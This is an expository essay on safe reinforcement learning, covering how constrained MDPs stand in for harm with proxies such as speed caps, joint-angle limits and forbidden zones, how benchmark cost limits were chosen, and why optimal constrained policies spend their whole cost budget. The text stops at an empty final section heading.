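# Speed Caps, Joint Limits and Forbidden Zones as Stand-ins for Safety in Constrained Reinforcement Learning

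## How constrained learning represents harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a *state*, a description of its situation, chooses an *action*, and receives a number called the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, today usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward over a run, or *episode*. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to do no harm along the way, where harm means the injury or breakage that the designer wants to prevent. Researchers usually limit a physical proxy for harm instead of measuring the harm itself. The proxy is a quantity, such as speed or distance, that a simulator or sensor can report at every step.

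A mobile robot might have to cross a room with people in it. The state contains the positions and velocities of the robot and the people, the action is a velocity command, and the reward is progress towards the far door. That reward doesn't account for people, so a policy that maximizes it will steer around someone only where a collision would slow the robot down. In *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a similar robot, with a top speed of 1.2 metres per second, to follow one person among 40 in simulated rooms up to 20 metres on a side. They later ran the policy on a small wheeled machine.

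### The constrained problem

The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It keeps the reward and adds a second number at every step, the cost. A *cost function* assigns that number according to whether something unsafe happened. For a policy π, with reward r_t and cost c_t at step t, the two totals are

J_r(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]  and  J_c(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c_t ].

E is the average over everything left to chance, such as where people start and how they move. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less; many experiments drop it and simply add up the episode. The problem is then to

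maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Here d is the *cost limit*, also called the budget or threshold. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed this formulation as the standard way to state safety requirements in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and describe d as a number that a human selects. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. Gong and colleagues use three costs, which cover distance from the person the robot follows, intrusion on other people and closeness to obstacles.

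The simplest cost is an *indicator cost*, which is 1 when the agent breaches a condition and 0 otherwise. Suppose the crossing robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends within half a metre of a person. Without discounting, J_c is the average number of such steps per crossing. A step spent 49 centimetres from someone incurs the same cost as a step spent colliding with them. The constraint also limits only the average. If d is 25, the CMDP permits a policy that spends 200 steps too close to people in one crossing out of ten and none in the other nine, because its expected cost is 20.

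### Why researchers separated safety from reward

Instead of keeping a second total, a designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each step too close to a person, but the right penalty is hard to choose. Ray and colleagues point out that if it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may fail to learn anything. For the crossing robot, the best response to a huge penalty may be to stay by the door. No formula converts a safety requirement into the right penalty in a way that a designer could check before training. Ray and colleagues add that a fixed penalty, even one that eventually produces a safe policy, does not provide for safety while the agent is still learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of a penalty that is too small, in which an agent with a collision penalty of −100 may still choose the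 collision if it expects more reward elsewhere.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same case for deep learning in general. A penalty coefficient sets the exchange rate between two quantities, which may have different units, and only indirectly determines the level of the penalized quantity. In one of their examples, which required at least half of a network's parameters to be zero, finding a coefficient that came acceptably close took seven full training runs. Sometimes no coefficient works. Another of their examples is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x no higher than some limit under 1. The solution is where sin x equals the limit. Minimizing cos x plus a fixed multiple of sin x never finds it, because the minimum is at one end of the interval for small multiples and at the other end for large ones.

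Gong and colleagues compared the two approaches on their robot. With penalties, doubling the weight on human safety moved the share of test episodes with a human collision from 12.88% to 12.80%. Doubling the weight on staying close to the followed person left the average distance at 2.26 metres and raised human collisions to 15.44%. With cost limits, the policy responded as intended, and human collisions ranged from 8.80% under the most cautious setting to 14.24% under the least cautious. The comparison is a little uneven, because the cautious setting tightened the human-safety limit and loosened the following limit at once, whereas the penalty runs changed one weight at a time. Still, doubling the safety weight had almost no effect on collisions, as one would expect from the argument against penalties.

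*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) shows that, for a broad class of policies, the constrained problem and the weighted-sum problem have the same curve of best trade-offs between reward and cost. This suggests that a designer who knew the right weight would lose nothing by using it. But *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the right policy lies on that curve and no fixed weighting singles it out. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a point between them, where it cannot stay for two steps running. If the regions are worth less than the midpoint, the agent returns to the midpoint too often. If they are worth more, it stays in one of them, and if all three are worth the same, every policy scores the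 same.

Perhaps the best reason for a separate limit is accountability. As Ramirez and colleagues observe, anyone can check, report or contest a stated level, and relaxing it visibly changes the problem, while lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for routine tuning. They think penalties may suit soft preferences better. But a stated limit only lets people check the level of the proxy. Ray and colleagues consider the objection that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want, since a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function. They reply that constraints can be combined with methods that learn from human data, and that a rule such as not striking a human should carry over from one task to the next. This is a reasonable defence of using constraints, but it leaves open whether a hand-written cost captures the harm.

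### How training enforces a limit

The most common approach is the *Lagrangian method*. It turns the constrained problem back into a weighted sum,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d),

and adjusts the weight λ during training. The algorithm improves the policy for the current λ, measures the average cost, and then raises λ if the cost is above d or lowers it, never below zero, if the cost is under d. In effect λ is the price of a unit of cost in units of reward. When the crossing robot spends too many steps near people, the price goes up until detours pay; when it has budget to spare, the price falls and shortcuts pay again.

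Lagrangian methods pull the average cost towards the limit d but don't guarantee that the limit is met. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes how the cost oscillates and overshoots during training, and borrows damping terms from control engineering to steady it. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,480 training runs on eight tasks. The best value of the multiplier λ varied with the task and the limit, and results varied enough between runs that a method could meet the limit on average and still break it in individual runs.

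A *safety filter* works on single actions. The policy proposes an action a_nom, and the filter executes the nearest action that satisfies a safety condition. In the usual formula, given in *FAITH* (2026), the filter chooses the action a that minimizes ‖a − a_nom‖² subject to B(s, a) ≤ 0, where B encodes which actions are admissible in state s. If the policy proposes full speed towards a person, the filter might substitute a slower speed or a slight turn. An ideal filter intervenes only when an action would lead to a state from which eventual failure is unavoidable. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that such a filter loses no long-run reward compared with the best safe policy.

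Both the filter and the proof take the definition of failure as given, so a filter that keeps the robot half a metre from everyone protects people only as well as that distance does. When every available action breaches the condition, as when someone steps out directly in front of a moving robot, there is no nearest admissible action. *FAITH* notes that the formula does not define a least-harm action for such cases.

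### From "do not injure anyone" to a number

Three choices separate the sentence "do not injure anyone" from a constraint that an algorithm can use.

The designer of a constraint has to choose what to measure. Ray and colleagues borrow from systems safety engineering, where avoiding harm in practice means avoiding hazards, the circumstances that lead to it. Common stand-ins for harm include speed, entry into a marked zone and contact with an object, all of which appear in the benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Gong and colleagues measure depth of intrusion. They draw a circle around each person, with a radius equal to the robot's radius plus the person's plus a buffer, and further circles around the places where that person will probably be over the next few steps. These later circles widen when recent predictions have been poor. The cost at each step is proportional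 to the deepest intrusion into any circle, which makes it more informative than an indicator cost, which is the same for every intrusion. But it ignores the robot's mass, its speed at contact and the part of the body it would hit, so the constraint limits how closely the robot approaches people but not how severe a collision would be. Actual collisions appear only in the reward, as one of the outcomes that end the task.

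Another choice is how to add up harm over time. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations. Four of them, without discounting, show how much this choice can matter for the crossing robot.

| What the rule limits | Condition | What the robot may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ c_t] ≤ d | Make some very bad crossings, if enough good ones offset them |
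| Probability of any breach | P(a breach at some step) ≤ δ | Breach the condition for any length of time, in a fraction δ of crossings |
| Total cost in every episode | P(Σ c_t ≤ d) = 1 | Use up to d in each crossing |
| Cost at every step | P(c_t ≤ d) = 1 for all t | Stay at d from start to finish |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. According to the survey, the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting the expected number to 0.01 therefore also limits that probability to 1%. A limit of 25 doesn't constrain the probability, which can never exceed 1 anyway. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent. They developed a training method that accepts either one and tested it on a humanoid robot and a small drone.

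An average can hide rare episodes with much higher costs. *Saute RL* (2022) reports that a Lagrangian method on a simulated driving task had a mean safety cost of 16.65 per episode during training, but one episode in ten reached 51 or more and one in a hundred reached about 64. A variant that targeted the worst episodes lowered the mean to 1.02, but one episode in a hundred still reached 39. If cost tracked injury at all, one would expect most of the injury to occur in those rare episodes.

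The last choice is *where to set the limit*, on which the literature offers the least guidance. Spoor and colleagues remark that people often set it arbitrarily in practice. They base their own recommended limits on the curve of reward against cost. For one task they suggest both 20 and 150, one from a part of the curve where tightening the limit lowers reward a lot and the other from a part where it lowers reward little. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but it does not measure how much harm a cost of 20 or 150 represents. Gong and colleagues describe their limits as having direct behavioural meaning, and the robot's behaviour did change with them. With the human-safety limit at 3.6, in units of scaled intrusion depth summed over an episode, the robot hit a person in 10.72% of test episodes. A reader could not have calculated that percentage from the limit, and neither number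 measures injuries.

### Two boundaries and two questions

The word "boundary" has two meanings in this field. The *state boundary* is the physical limit the designer sets, such as a speed cap or the half-metre circle around a person, and the robot can be at that limit at a given moment. The *budget boundary* is the set of policies whose expected cost, averaged over many crossings, is exactly d.

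A policy can be on the budget boundary without being near the state boundary, or the reverse. With an indicator cost and d set to 25, a robot that spends an average of 25 steps per crossing inside people's circles is on the budget boundary, though it spends hardly any time at the circles' edges. A robot that passes everyone at 51 centimetres has a cost of zero, though it repeatedly comes close to the state boundary. Setting d to zero, a limiting case that Oh and colleagues discuss, rules out the first robot but still allows the second. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain conditions the best permitted policy uses its entire cost allowance, a result that concerns only the budget boundary.

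For any constraint of this kind, whether the learner runs to the limit is a separate question from whether the limit tracks harm, that is, whether the designer drew it roughly where injury or damage begins. Evidence on one does not settle the other. Boundary-hugging occurs when a learner runs to the limit because it can trade the remaining margin for reward, and it can happen whether the limit is well or badly placed. A robot may hug a well-placed limit without doing harm, or stay far inside a badly placed one and still hurt someone.

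Ray and colleagues assume an answer to the second question when they argue for constraints. They write that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which lowering the measured quantity further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and that the cost limit corresponds to this point. For the crossing robot, this would mean that steps inside the half-metre circle add meaningful risk only once they exceed the budget. Whether that is true depends on how fast the robot can brake, how heavy it is and who is in the room, not on the CMDP.

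## What the benchmark constraints measure

Researchers who compare safe learning algorithms often take their cost functions from a benchmark, a shared set of simulated tasks with predefined rewards and costs. The cost functions in the main benchmarks are therefore good evidence of what "safe" has meant in this field. Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019, in the same paper that argued for the CMDP. Ji and colleagues extended it in 2023 as Safety-Gymnasium, which added speed caps and robotic hands. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt some of these tasks to run on graphics processors and added new ones. All three rely mainly on versions of MuJoCo, a physics simulator that calculates how bodies move and collide.

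The benchmarks' constraints use a few kinds of check. In the formulas below, 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and w, β and δ are scaling constants. The constraint definitions seldom name a harm, so the harms given are plausible interpretations.

| What the simulator checks | Cost at each step | Harm it could stand for | What the formula leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
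| Entry into a marked zone | 1[inside zone] | Exposure to a danger at that spot | What the danger is and how bad it is |
| Contact with an object | 1[contact] | Breaking something or hitting someone | Force, mass, speed, and what the object is |
| Speed | 1[v > v_limit] | A harder collision | Mass, and whether anyone is nearby |
| Angle of a finger joint | 1[angle outside −10° to 10°] | Strain on the joint | The load on the finger |
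| Height of the body | w · max(0, h − h_max)/δ | Hitting a low ceiling | Impact speed and the part that hits |
| Feet on the floor | β · 1[contact], summed over restricted feet | Weight on a damaged leg | How much weight |
| Position in the arena | 1[outside boundary] | Leaving a safe working area | What lies outside |

### Zones and objects

In Safety Gym, a robot moves around an arena to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. *Hazards* are circles on the floor that it should not enter. *Vases* are small blocks that represent fragile objects, and touching or moving one incurs a cost. The robot should also avoid touching *pillars*, which are fixed obstacles, and *gremlins*, which are moving objects. Pressing the wrong *button* incurs a cost too. Ray and colleagues use indicator costs throughout, and in their experiments they combine all the requirements into a single sum, to which each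 step adds 1 if anything unsafe happened.

In the button-pressing tasks, pressing the wrong button adds the same cost as driving into a gremlin at full speed, and doing both in the same step adds no more than doing one. The cost depends on how long contact lasts, not how forceful it is, so a robot that rams a pillar and bounces off incurs a lower cost than one that leans gently against it for twenty steps. Hazards are even further from any injury because they have no physical presence in the simulation, and entering one only increases the cost.

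Ray and colleagues track the average cost per step over the whole of training because, they write, equal sums of costs "typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk". That assumption may be reasonable for one kind of hazard, but it is hard to accept across all five elements. What counts as unsafe also varies between tasks. The robot may hit a vase at no cost in the easier goal-reaching task, and a pillar at no cost in the easier box-pushing task.

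Tomilin and colleagues grade some of these costs. For their round zones, the cost is proportional to max(0, 1 − d/r), where d is the distance to the hazard and r is its radius, so it is zero at the rim and largest at the centre. In Pathway, where a two-legged walker has to step between hazards, they square it, so a foot halfway to the centre incurs a quarter of the maximum cost. A graded cost is better than an indicator if the danger increases towards the centre, as it would around a fire. It would be wrong for a hole in the floor, because anyone who steps over the rim falls in.

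More surprisingly, their version of box-pushing assigns a cost only when the robot itself touches a hazard, and the block it pushes passes through hazards freely. Under the same rule, a warehouse robot could shove a crate into a group of people at no cost, as long as the robot didn't touch them.

### Speed caps

The velocity tasks reward a simulated body for moving forward quickly and put a cap on its speed. Ji and colleagues calculate the speed v as √(v_x² + v_y²) for a body that moves in a plane and as |v_x| for one that moves along a line. The cost is 1 at every step where v exceeds the cap.

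Speed matters because doubling it quadruples a body's kinetic energy, ½mv², which is the energy available to do damage. But the cost doesn't depend on the body's mass or on whether there is anyone to hit, and because it is an indicator, it is the same however far the body exceeds the cap.

According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation page, the benchmark's developers trained each body for a million steps with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores constraints, and set the cap at 50% of the maximum speed the body reached. The cap therefore depends on how fast PPO got the body to move in that amount of training. A better algorithm would have produced a higher cap for the same body, although the body would have been no less dangerous at any given speed.

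The speed caps that Tomilin and colleagues list for their easiest level are based on how fast an unconstrained learner could make each body go, rather than on harm. In metres per second, the caps are 3.21 for HalfCheetah, a runner that moves in a vertical plane; 2.62 for a four-legged body called Ant, the same figure as in Safety-Gymnasium; 2.34 for a two-legged walker; 1.41 for a humanoid; and 0.74 for a one-legged hopper. At its cap, HalfCheetah has about 19 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as the hopper has at its own. A designer trying to protect bystanders would need a reason for such a large difference, such as padding or a rounder shape.

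The cap also sets the difficulty. Tomilin and colleagues multiply the first-level cap by 0.75 for the second level and by 0.5 for the third, where Ant's limit is 1.31 metres per second. If the first-level cap is half of a learner's top speed, as the match with Safety-Gymnasium suggests, the third-level cap is about a quarter of it. A humanoid moving at 1.2 metres per second is within the limit at the first level and over it at the second, although its surroundings are no more dangerous.

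The half-speed rule also accounts for most of the reward lost to the constraint in these tasks. Ji and colleagues report that on the velocity tasks a Lagrangian method reduced cost by 98% compared with PPO and gave up 45% of the reward. A loss of roughly that size is to be expected when the reward depends mostly on speed and the cap is half of what PPO can reach. The 45% is therefore a poor estimate of how much performance a real machine would lose by operating safely. According to Safety-Gymnasium, the velocity tasks have significant implications for robotics, autonomous vehicles and industrial automation. Speed limits matter in all of those fields, but nobody there would set them at half the top speed a learning algorithm reaches.

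### Joints, heights and feet

Safety-Gymnasium also includes a pair of simulated robotic hands. The right hand has to throw a ball to the left hand, which catches it and puts it in a target position. In the task Safety Joint, one joint of the forefinger can move 20 degrees in either direction, and the cost is 1 whenever it is more than 10 degrees from the middle. Safety Finger also constrains two more joints of the same finger, which can bend from 0 to 90 degrees but must stay between 22.5 and 67.5. The cost is 1 if any of the three joints is outside its allowed range.

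In every case the permitted range is exactly the middle half of the joint's full range. That looks like a rule of thumb, much like the half-speed cap, and Ji and colleagues give no mechanical reason for it in their definitions. A limit on a finger joint could protect a tendon or a motor, or keep the finger from trapping someone's hand, but those risks depend on load as well as angle. Because the constraint measures only angle, an empty finger at 11 degrees counts as a violation even though a finger crushing something at 9 degrees does not.

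The height constraint in CRAX is more closely tied to a recognisable danger. A humanoid has to move forward under what the designers describe as a low ceiling, and the cost grows with its height above a limit of 1.30 metres at the first level and 1.00 metre at the third. However, the limit applies to the humanoid's centre of mass, so the humanoid could satisfy the constraint with its head or an arm well above where a real ceiling would be.

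It is harder to say what harm the foot constraint represents. In the task Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk without putting certain feet on the floor, two at the first level and four at the third. Tomilin and colleagues describe this as a way of forcing unusual gaits. The constraint is a poor model of a damaged leg that should not carry weight, because the formula assigns the same cost to a light touch as to a full step. It is probably best understood as a way of making the walking task harder.

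### Costs based on force and damage

Other benchmarks have used quantities closer to injury. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, built a suite of simulated tasks around the difficulties that real machines pose. Some of their constraints are familiar, such as ranges for joint angles and caps on joint speeds. But they also limit the force on a four-legged robot's feet, and for a humanoid they define a dangerous fall by the force on its head and torso:

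F_head < F_max,1 and F_torso < F_max,2.

Force on the head indicates a bad fall much better than the head's position does. This suite also runs on MuJoCo, so the simulator did not prevent Safety Gym's designers from using force. There may be practical reasons to avoid it. Tomilin and colleagues note that the standard version of MuJoCo and the version for graphics processors resolve contacts differently, which would make a force limit harder to transfer between benchmarks than a limit on position or speed.

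The force limits still have some of the same weaknesses. They are binary, and adjusting a single coefficient between 0 and 1 makes them stricter or looser, so they do not mark a fixed point at which damage begins. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also say their constraints are "intended to avoid self-harm", and the head in the formula is the robot's. They acknowledge that constraints may serve other purposes, including the physical safety of users and operators, and their software lets users define constraints for these.

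*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) is a benchmark built on the video game Doom. In one task the agent has to get to the bottom of a cave, and a longer fall incurs a higher cost because it does more damage. In another the agent fires rockets at distant enemies, and the cost rises with the number of neutral characters it harms. Both costs measure the severity of the damage instead of a speed or position that might lead to it.

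The damage is defined only by the rules of a game, though. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy concede that the game engine does not capture the detailed physics of real settings. So the benchmark whose costs most resemble harm also has the physics least like a robot's. Even so, the same standard algorithms run on it, which shows that a constrained learning problem can include severity and remain manageable.

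### The origin of the limit of 25

The customary cost limit is 25. Ray and colleagues used d = 25 in all their constrained experiments, with episodes of 1,000 steps, which allows something unsafe to happen in 2.5% of steps on average. They give no reason for the number, and Safety Gym itself does not set a limit.

A cost limit of 25 then became a convention. Ji and colleagues used it for every algorithm they tested. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its cost per episode stays below 25, and they use that limit for episodes of very different lengths. If each step in breach adds 1 to the cost, a cost of 25 means breaches in 12.5% of the steps in a 200-step episode of their arm-reaching task and 1.25% of the steps in a 2,000-step episode of their velocity task. The duration of a step also depends on the body, so 25 steps above the speed cap total 1.25 seconds per episode for Ant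 and 0.2 seconds for the hopper.

For the graded costs, the limit of 25 applies to a total of depths or heights, not a count of unsafe steps. In two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, PPO ended with a cost below 25 even though it ignored cost, so the limit did not rule out the behavior it learned.

Setting a limit at the saturation point that Ray and colleagues had in mind would require evidence about how harm varies with cost, and none of these benchmarks reports any. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy state directly that they chose their default budgets by experiment, to pose "a substantial challenge while allowing for some margin of error". They were setting how hard the task should be for an algorithm, and most such limits are probably set this way.

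### What a benchmark needs from a cost

The benchmark designers do not claim much realism. Ray and colleagues describe Safety Gym's contents as "inspired by (though not exact simulations of)" practical safety issues in robotics. Ji and colleagues write that constraints centred on people are paramount when humans and AI systems work together, and that their benchmark does not fully include them. They add that results may have limited transfer to complex, safety-critical applications. Tomilin and colleagues list more technical limitations for CRAX. It lacks some types of collision, and they tested only limits on expected total cost.

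Abstract costs also have a good defence, since these benchmarks exist to compare algorithms. For that purpose, a cost has to conflict with reward, so that no algorithm can satisfy the limit by accident, but it doesn't have to represent an injury. Ray and colleagues checked for this conflict by running learners that ignored cost, and these earned high rewards through actions that the cost function counted as unsafe. Tomilin and colleagues state the same aim. In the hardest version of their circling task, the orbit that PPO learned for reward lies outside the permitted arena.

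Several of these choices make more sense as ways to test and compare learning algorithms than as measures of harm. A cap at half of a learner's top speed restricts both fast and slow robots, whereas a single cap based on injury might not restrict the slow ones. Ray and colleagues explain that their five elements pose different problems for a learner, since a robot can drive through a hazard or push a vase aside, while a gremlin can move towards the robot. Using the same limit across papers makes their results easier to compare, even if the limit is unexplained.

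This defence seems right about whether an algorithm can keep a given number below a given limit. It is weaker as a guide to choosing an algorithm for a real machine, because the ranking may depend on the kind of cost. In CRAX, no algorithm was best on every task. FOCOPS did best where a robot had to steer around hazards and worst in several of the walking tasks. The robots' bodies and the rewards also differed between those tasks, so the form of the cost may not explain the result. Still, someone worried about rare, severe impacts has little reason to assume that the best algorithm for limiting the number of unsafe steps will also be the best for preventing such impacts.

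The defence also does not justify using the word "safe" in a table of results. For the CRAX humanoid at the easiest level, "safe" means that the robot spent, on average, less than about 0.4 seconds per episode moving faster than 1.41 metres per second, roughly a person's walking pace.

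## Why the best permitted policy uses the whole budget

The choice of cost and limit matters because a good optimizer will use whatever the limit allows. Fan and colleagues prove that, in a CMDP, if every policy that maximizes reward without regard to cost breaks the limit d, then every best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly d. The result is easiest to see when the agent has only two actions.

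### Two routes

Suppose a robot can cross a room by a slow route, which earns a reward of 10 at no cost, or by a fast route through a crowd, which earns 20 at a cost of 100. The limit on expected cost is 25. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its expected reward is 10 + 10p and its expected cost is 100p. Reward rises with p, so the best permitted policy uses the whole budget of 25 by taking the fast route a quarter of the time, for an expected reward of 12.5.

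| Cost limit d | Share of crossings by the fast route | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10 | 0 |
| 25 | One in four | 12.5 | 25 |
| 50 | One in two | 15 | 50 |
| 100 | All | 20 | 100 |
| 150 | All | 20 | 100 |

Up to a limit of 100, each extra unit of budget raises the best achievable reward by 0.1. The Lagrangian method also scores the two routes equally when the weight λ is 0.1, since 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 10, so here too no fixed weight singles out the best policy.

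With a limit of 25, three out of four crossings have a cost of zero and the other has a cost of 100, four times the limit. In that crossing, the robot behaves exactly as it would with no constraint.

This is a problem for Ray and colleagues' idea that the cost limit marks a saturation point for safety. Suppose they are right about this room, and a crossing with a cost of 25 or less is harmless while one with a cost of 100 is not. The best permitted policy still does harm in a quarter of its crossings, because the limit applies only to the average cost. A saturation point for single crossings would justify limiting the cost of every crossing instead.

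### Occupancy measures and the proof

The general proof also mixes a cautious policy with a rewarding one, but reward isn't linear in the policy. Changing the action in one state changes which states come later, so averaging two policies' action probabilities doesn't generally average their rewards.

The *occupancy measure* gets around this. It records the share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

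ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

Expected reward and cost are weighted sums of these shares. For cost,

J_c = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. With an indicator cost and γ = 0.999, for example, a robot that spends 2.5% of its discounted time too close to people has an expected cost of 0.025 × 1,000 = 25. If the shares change in proportion, so does the cost.

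Not every table of shares is achievable, because a robot has to arrive in a state before it can spend time there. The share of time in each state s′ must equal what comes from starting there plus what comes from moving there:

Σ_a ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a),

where μ is the distribution of starting states and P gives the probability of each move. These equations are linear. If two tables satisfy them, any weighted average of the two does too, and some policy produces it. To find that policy, one divides each ρ(s, a) by the total share of time in state s, which gives the probability of action a there.

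Maximizing reward under a cost limit is therefore a *linear program*, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear conditions. This view is much older than the boundary theorem. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) characterized the achievable occupancy measures and used them to reduce the constrained problem to a linear program. The course notes *Linear programming formulation* give the full program, and the cost limit adds only one line to it.

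Fan and colleagues state their theorem for problems with finitely many states and actions, over all policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. They assume that at least one policy meets the limit, and that every policy that maximizes reward when the limit is ignored exceeds it. They prove the theorem by contradiction.

1. Suppose some best permitted policy π* has an expected cost below d.
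2. Let π_r be a policy that maximizes reward with no limit. By assumption its cost is above d. Its reward must also be strictly higher than that of π*. If the two rewards were equal, π* would be an unconstrained maximizer that meets the limit, and the assumption excludes that.
3. Mix the two occupancy measures, giving weight λ to π_r and 1 − λ to π*. (This λ is a share, not the price in the Lagrangian method.) By linearity, the mix has reward (1 − λ) J_r(π*) + λ J_r(π_r), which is higher than J_r(π*) for any λ above zero.
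4. The cost of the mix is (1 − λ) J_c(π*) + λ J_c(π_r). It stays within d as long as λ is no larger than (d − J_c(π*)) / (J_c(π_r) − J_c(π*)). That bound is positive, so some mix meets the limit and earns more than π*, which contradicts the choice of π* as best.

For the two routes, the bound in step 4 is (25 − 0)/(100 − 0) = 1/4, which gives the same one-in-four mix as before. The proof doesn't depend on what the cost measures, so it applies equally to a cost that tracks injury closely and to one that counts steps on a painted circle.

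Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) had already proved a closely related theorem in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They call a problem *tempting* if some policy earns more reward than the best permitted one, which it can do only by breaking the limit. Their Lemma 2 shows that in a tempting problem the best permitted policy's expected cost equals the limit. For finite problems, being tempting is equivalent to satisfying Fan and colleagues' assumption. If a problem isn't tempting, as Liu and colleagues point out, the designer can ignore the cost and use ordinary reinforcement learning. The designer can also change whether a problem is tempting by moving the limit, and the two-route problem stops being tempting at d = 100.

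Liu and colleagues' proof mixes whole episodes. At the start of each episode, the agent flips a weighted coin to choose between the tempting policy and the permitted one, and it remembers the result until the end. An ordinary policy can't store that result, so they enlarge the class of policies to include ones with memory. The proof with occupancy measures doesn't need this step. It constructs a policy that may randomize at every state instead of once at the start. This policy has the same expected reward and cost as the mixture, but its individual episodes can look quite different.

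### The same average from different episodes

The CMDP compares policies only by their averages, so a steady policy and an erratic one may rank equally. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simple example. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. One policy goes left exactly five times and then right, and always does 5 units of damage. Another goes left with probability 5/6 at each step and also does 5 units on average, but it does no damage in one episode out of six, more than 5 units in about a third of episodes and more than 10 in about 13%. Both policies earn an average reward of 5, and both are optimal under an expected-damage limit of 5.

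In other problems the best policy cannot avoid extreme episodes. In an example from *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the limit is B, and the agent incurs a cost of B by chance in half of all episodes. It can also choose an action that adds another B. The best policy under an average limit chooses that action half the time, so the expected cost is exactly B and one episode in four has a cost of 2B. If the chance cost is instead 50B and occurs in one episode out of 100, the same policy still has an expected cost of B, but one episode in 200 has a cost of 51B.

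Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that learned policies can behave in a similar way. They trained a simulated car to reach goals among hazards with a budget of 25. One version of their method limited the average cost. Its mean cost was 24.4, just under the budget, but 36% of its episodes went over, and those episodes had a mean cost of 46. Another version, which differed only in its constraint, limited the expected excess, E[max(0, C − 25)], where C is the cost of an episode. Its mean cost was 11, it went over budget in 9.4% of episodes, and its reward was only 2% lower, at 33.3 instead of 34.0. At least on this task, the learner gave up little reward by avoiding most of the over-budget episodes.

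### The edge of a forbidden zone

Whether the best policy also runs along the state boundary depends on the geometry of the task.

Suppose a robot must not enter a disc of radius 1. It starts 2 units to the left of the disc's centre, and its goal is 2 units to the right. The straight line between them has length 4 but passes through the disc. The shortest path around the disc follows a tangent from the start to the rim, the rim itself for a sixth of the circle, and then another tangent to the goal. Each tangent is √3 long and the arc is π/3, for a total of about 4.51.

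To keep a margin, the robot has to go around a larger disc. The shortest path around a disc of radius r has length

L(r) = 2√(4 − r²) + 2r arcsin(r/2).

A margin of 0.1, which makes r = 1.1, raises the length by about 2.45%, to about 4.62. Smaller margins add proportionally less, but they still lengthen the path. The slope of L at r = 1 is π/3, or about 1.05, so a margin of 0.01 adds about 0.01. If the reward depends only on arriving quickly, and touching the rim carries no penalty, the best path has no margin. A person walking around the same disc would probably leave a margin and not notice the extra 2.45%.

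The two boundaries can also interact. Suppose the limit permits an average of 0.5 units of travel inside the disc per crossing. A robot that takes the same path every time can cut a short chord across the arc, but this shortens its path by only about 0.005 units. If it instead drives straight through the middle on one crossing in four, travelling 2 units inside the disc, and follows the rim on the other three, it saves about 0.128 units per crossing on average. The second policy is much better by the CMDP's standard, although it sends the robot through the center of the forbidden zone.

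One of the field's standard tasks puts its best path on the boundary deliberately. In Circle, which comes from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), the agent earns reward for running around a large circle but must stay within a narrower strip. The original version with a humanoid uses a circle of radius 10 and a strip that reaches only 2.5 units either side of the centre line. There are no physical walls, only a cost of 1 at each step outside the strip. The reward at each step is

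R = (v · [−y, x]) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − 10|),

where x and y give the agent's position and v its velocity. For an agent running parallel to the edge of the strip, the numerator is its speed multiplied by its distance x from the centre line. Moving inwards from 2.5 to 2.25 cuts the numerator by a tenth and also takes the agent further from the target circle, which increases the denominator. Both effects favour the edge.

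Ji and colleagues kept this design in Safety-Gymnasium and marked the two straight segments that the optimal path follows. According to the *Circle* documentation page, the task has two boundary walls at its first constrained level and four at the next. An agent that runs beside the wall is doing what the designers intended. Such runs show what a learner does when reward increases all the way to the edge, but they are not evidence that constrained learners behave badly.

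### Where the result does not apply

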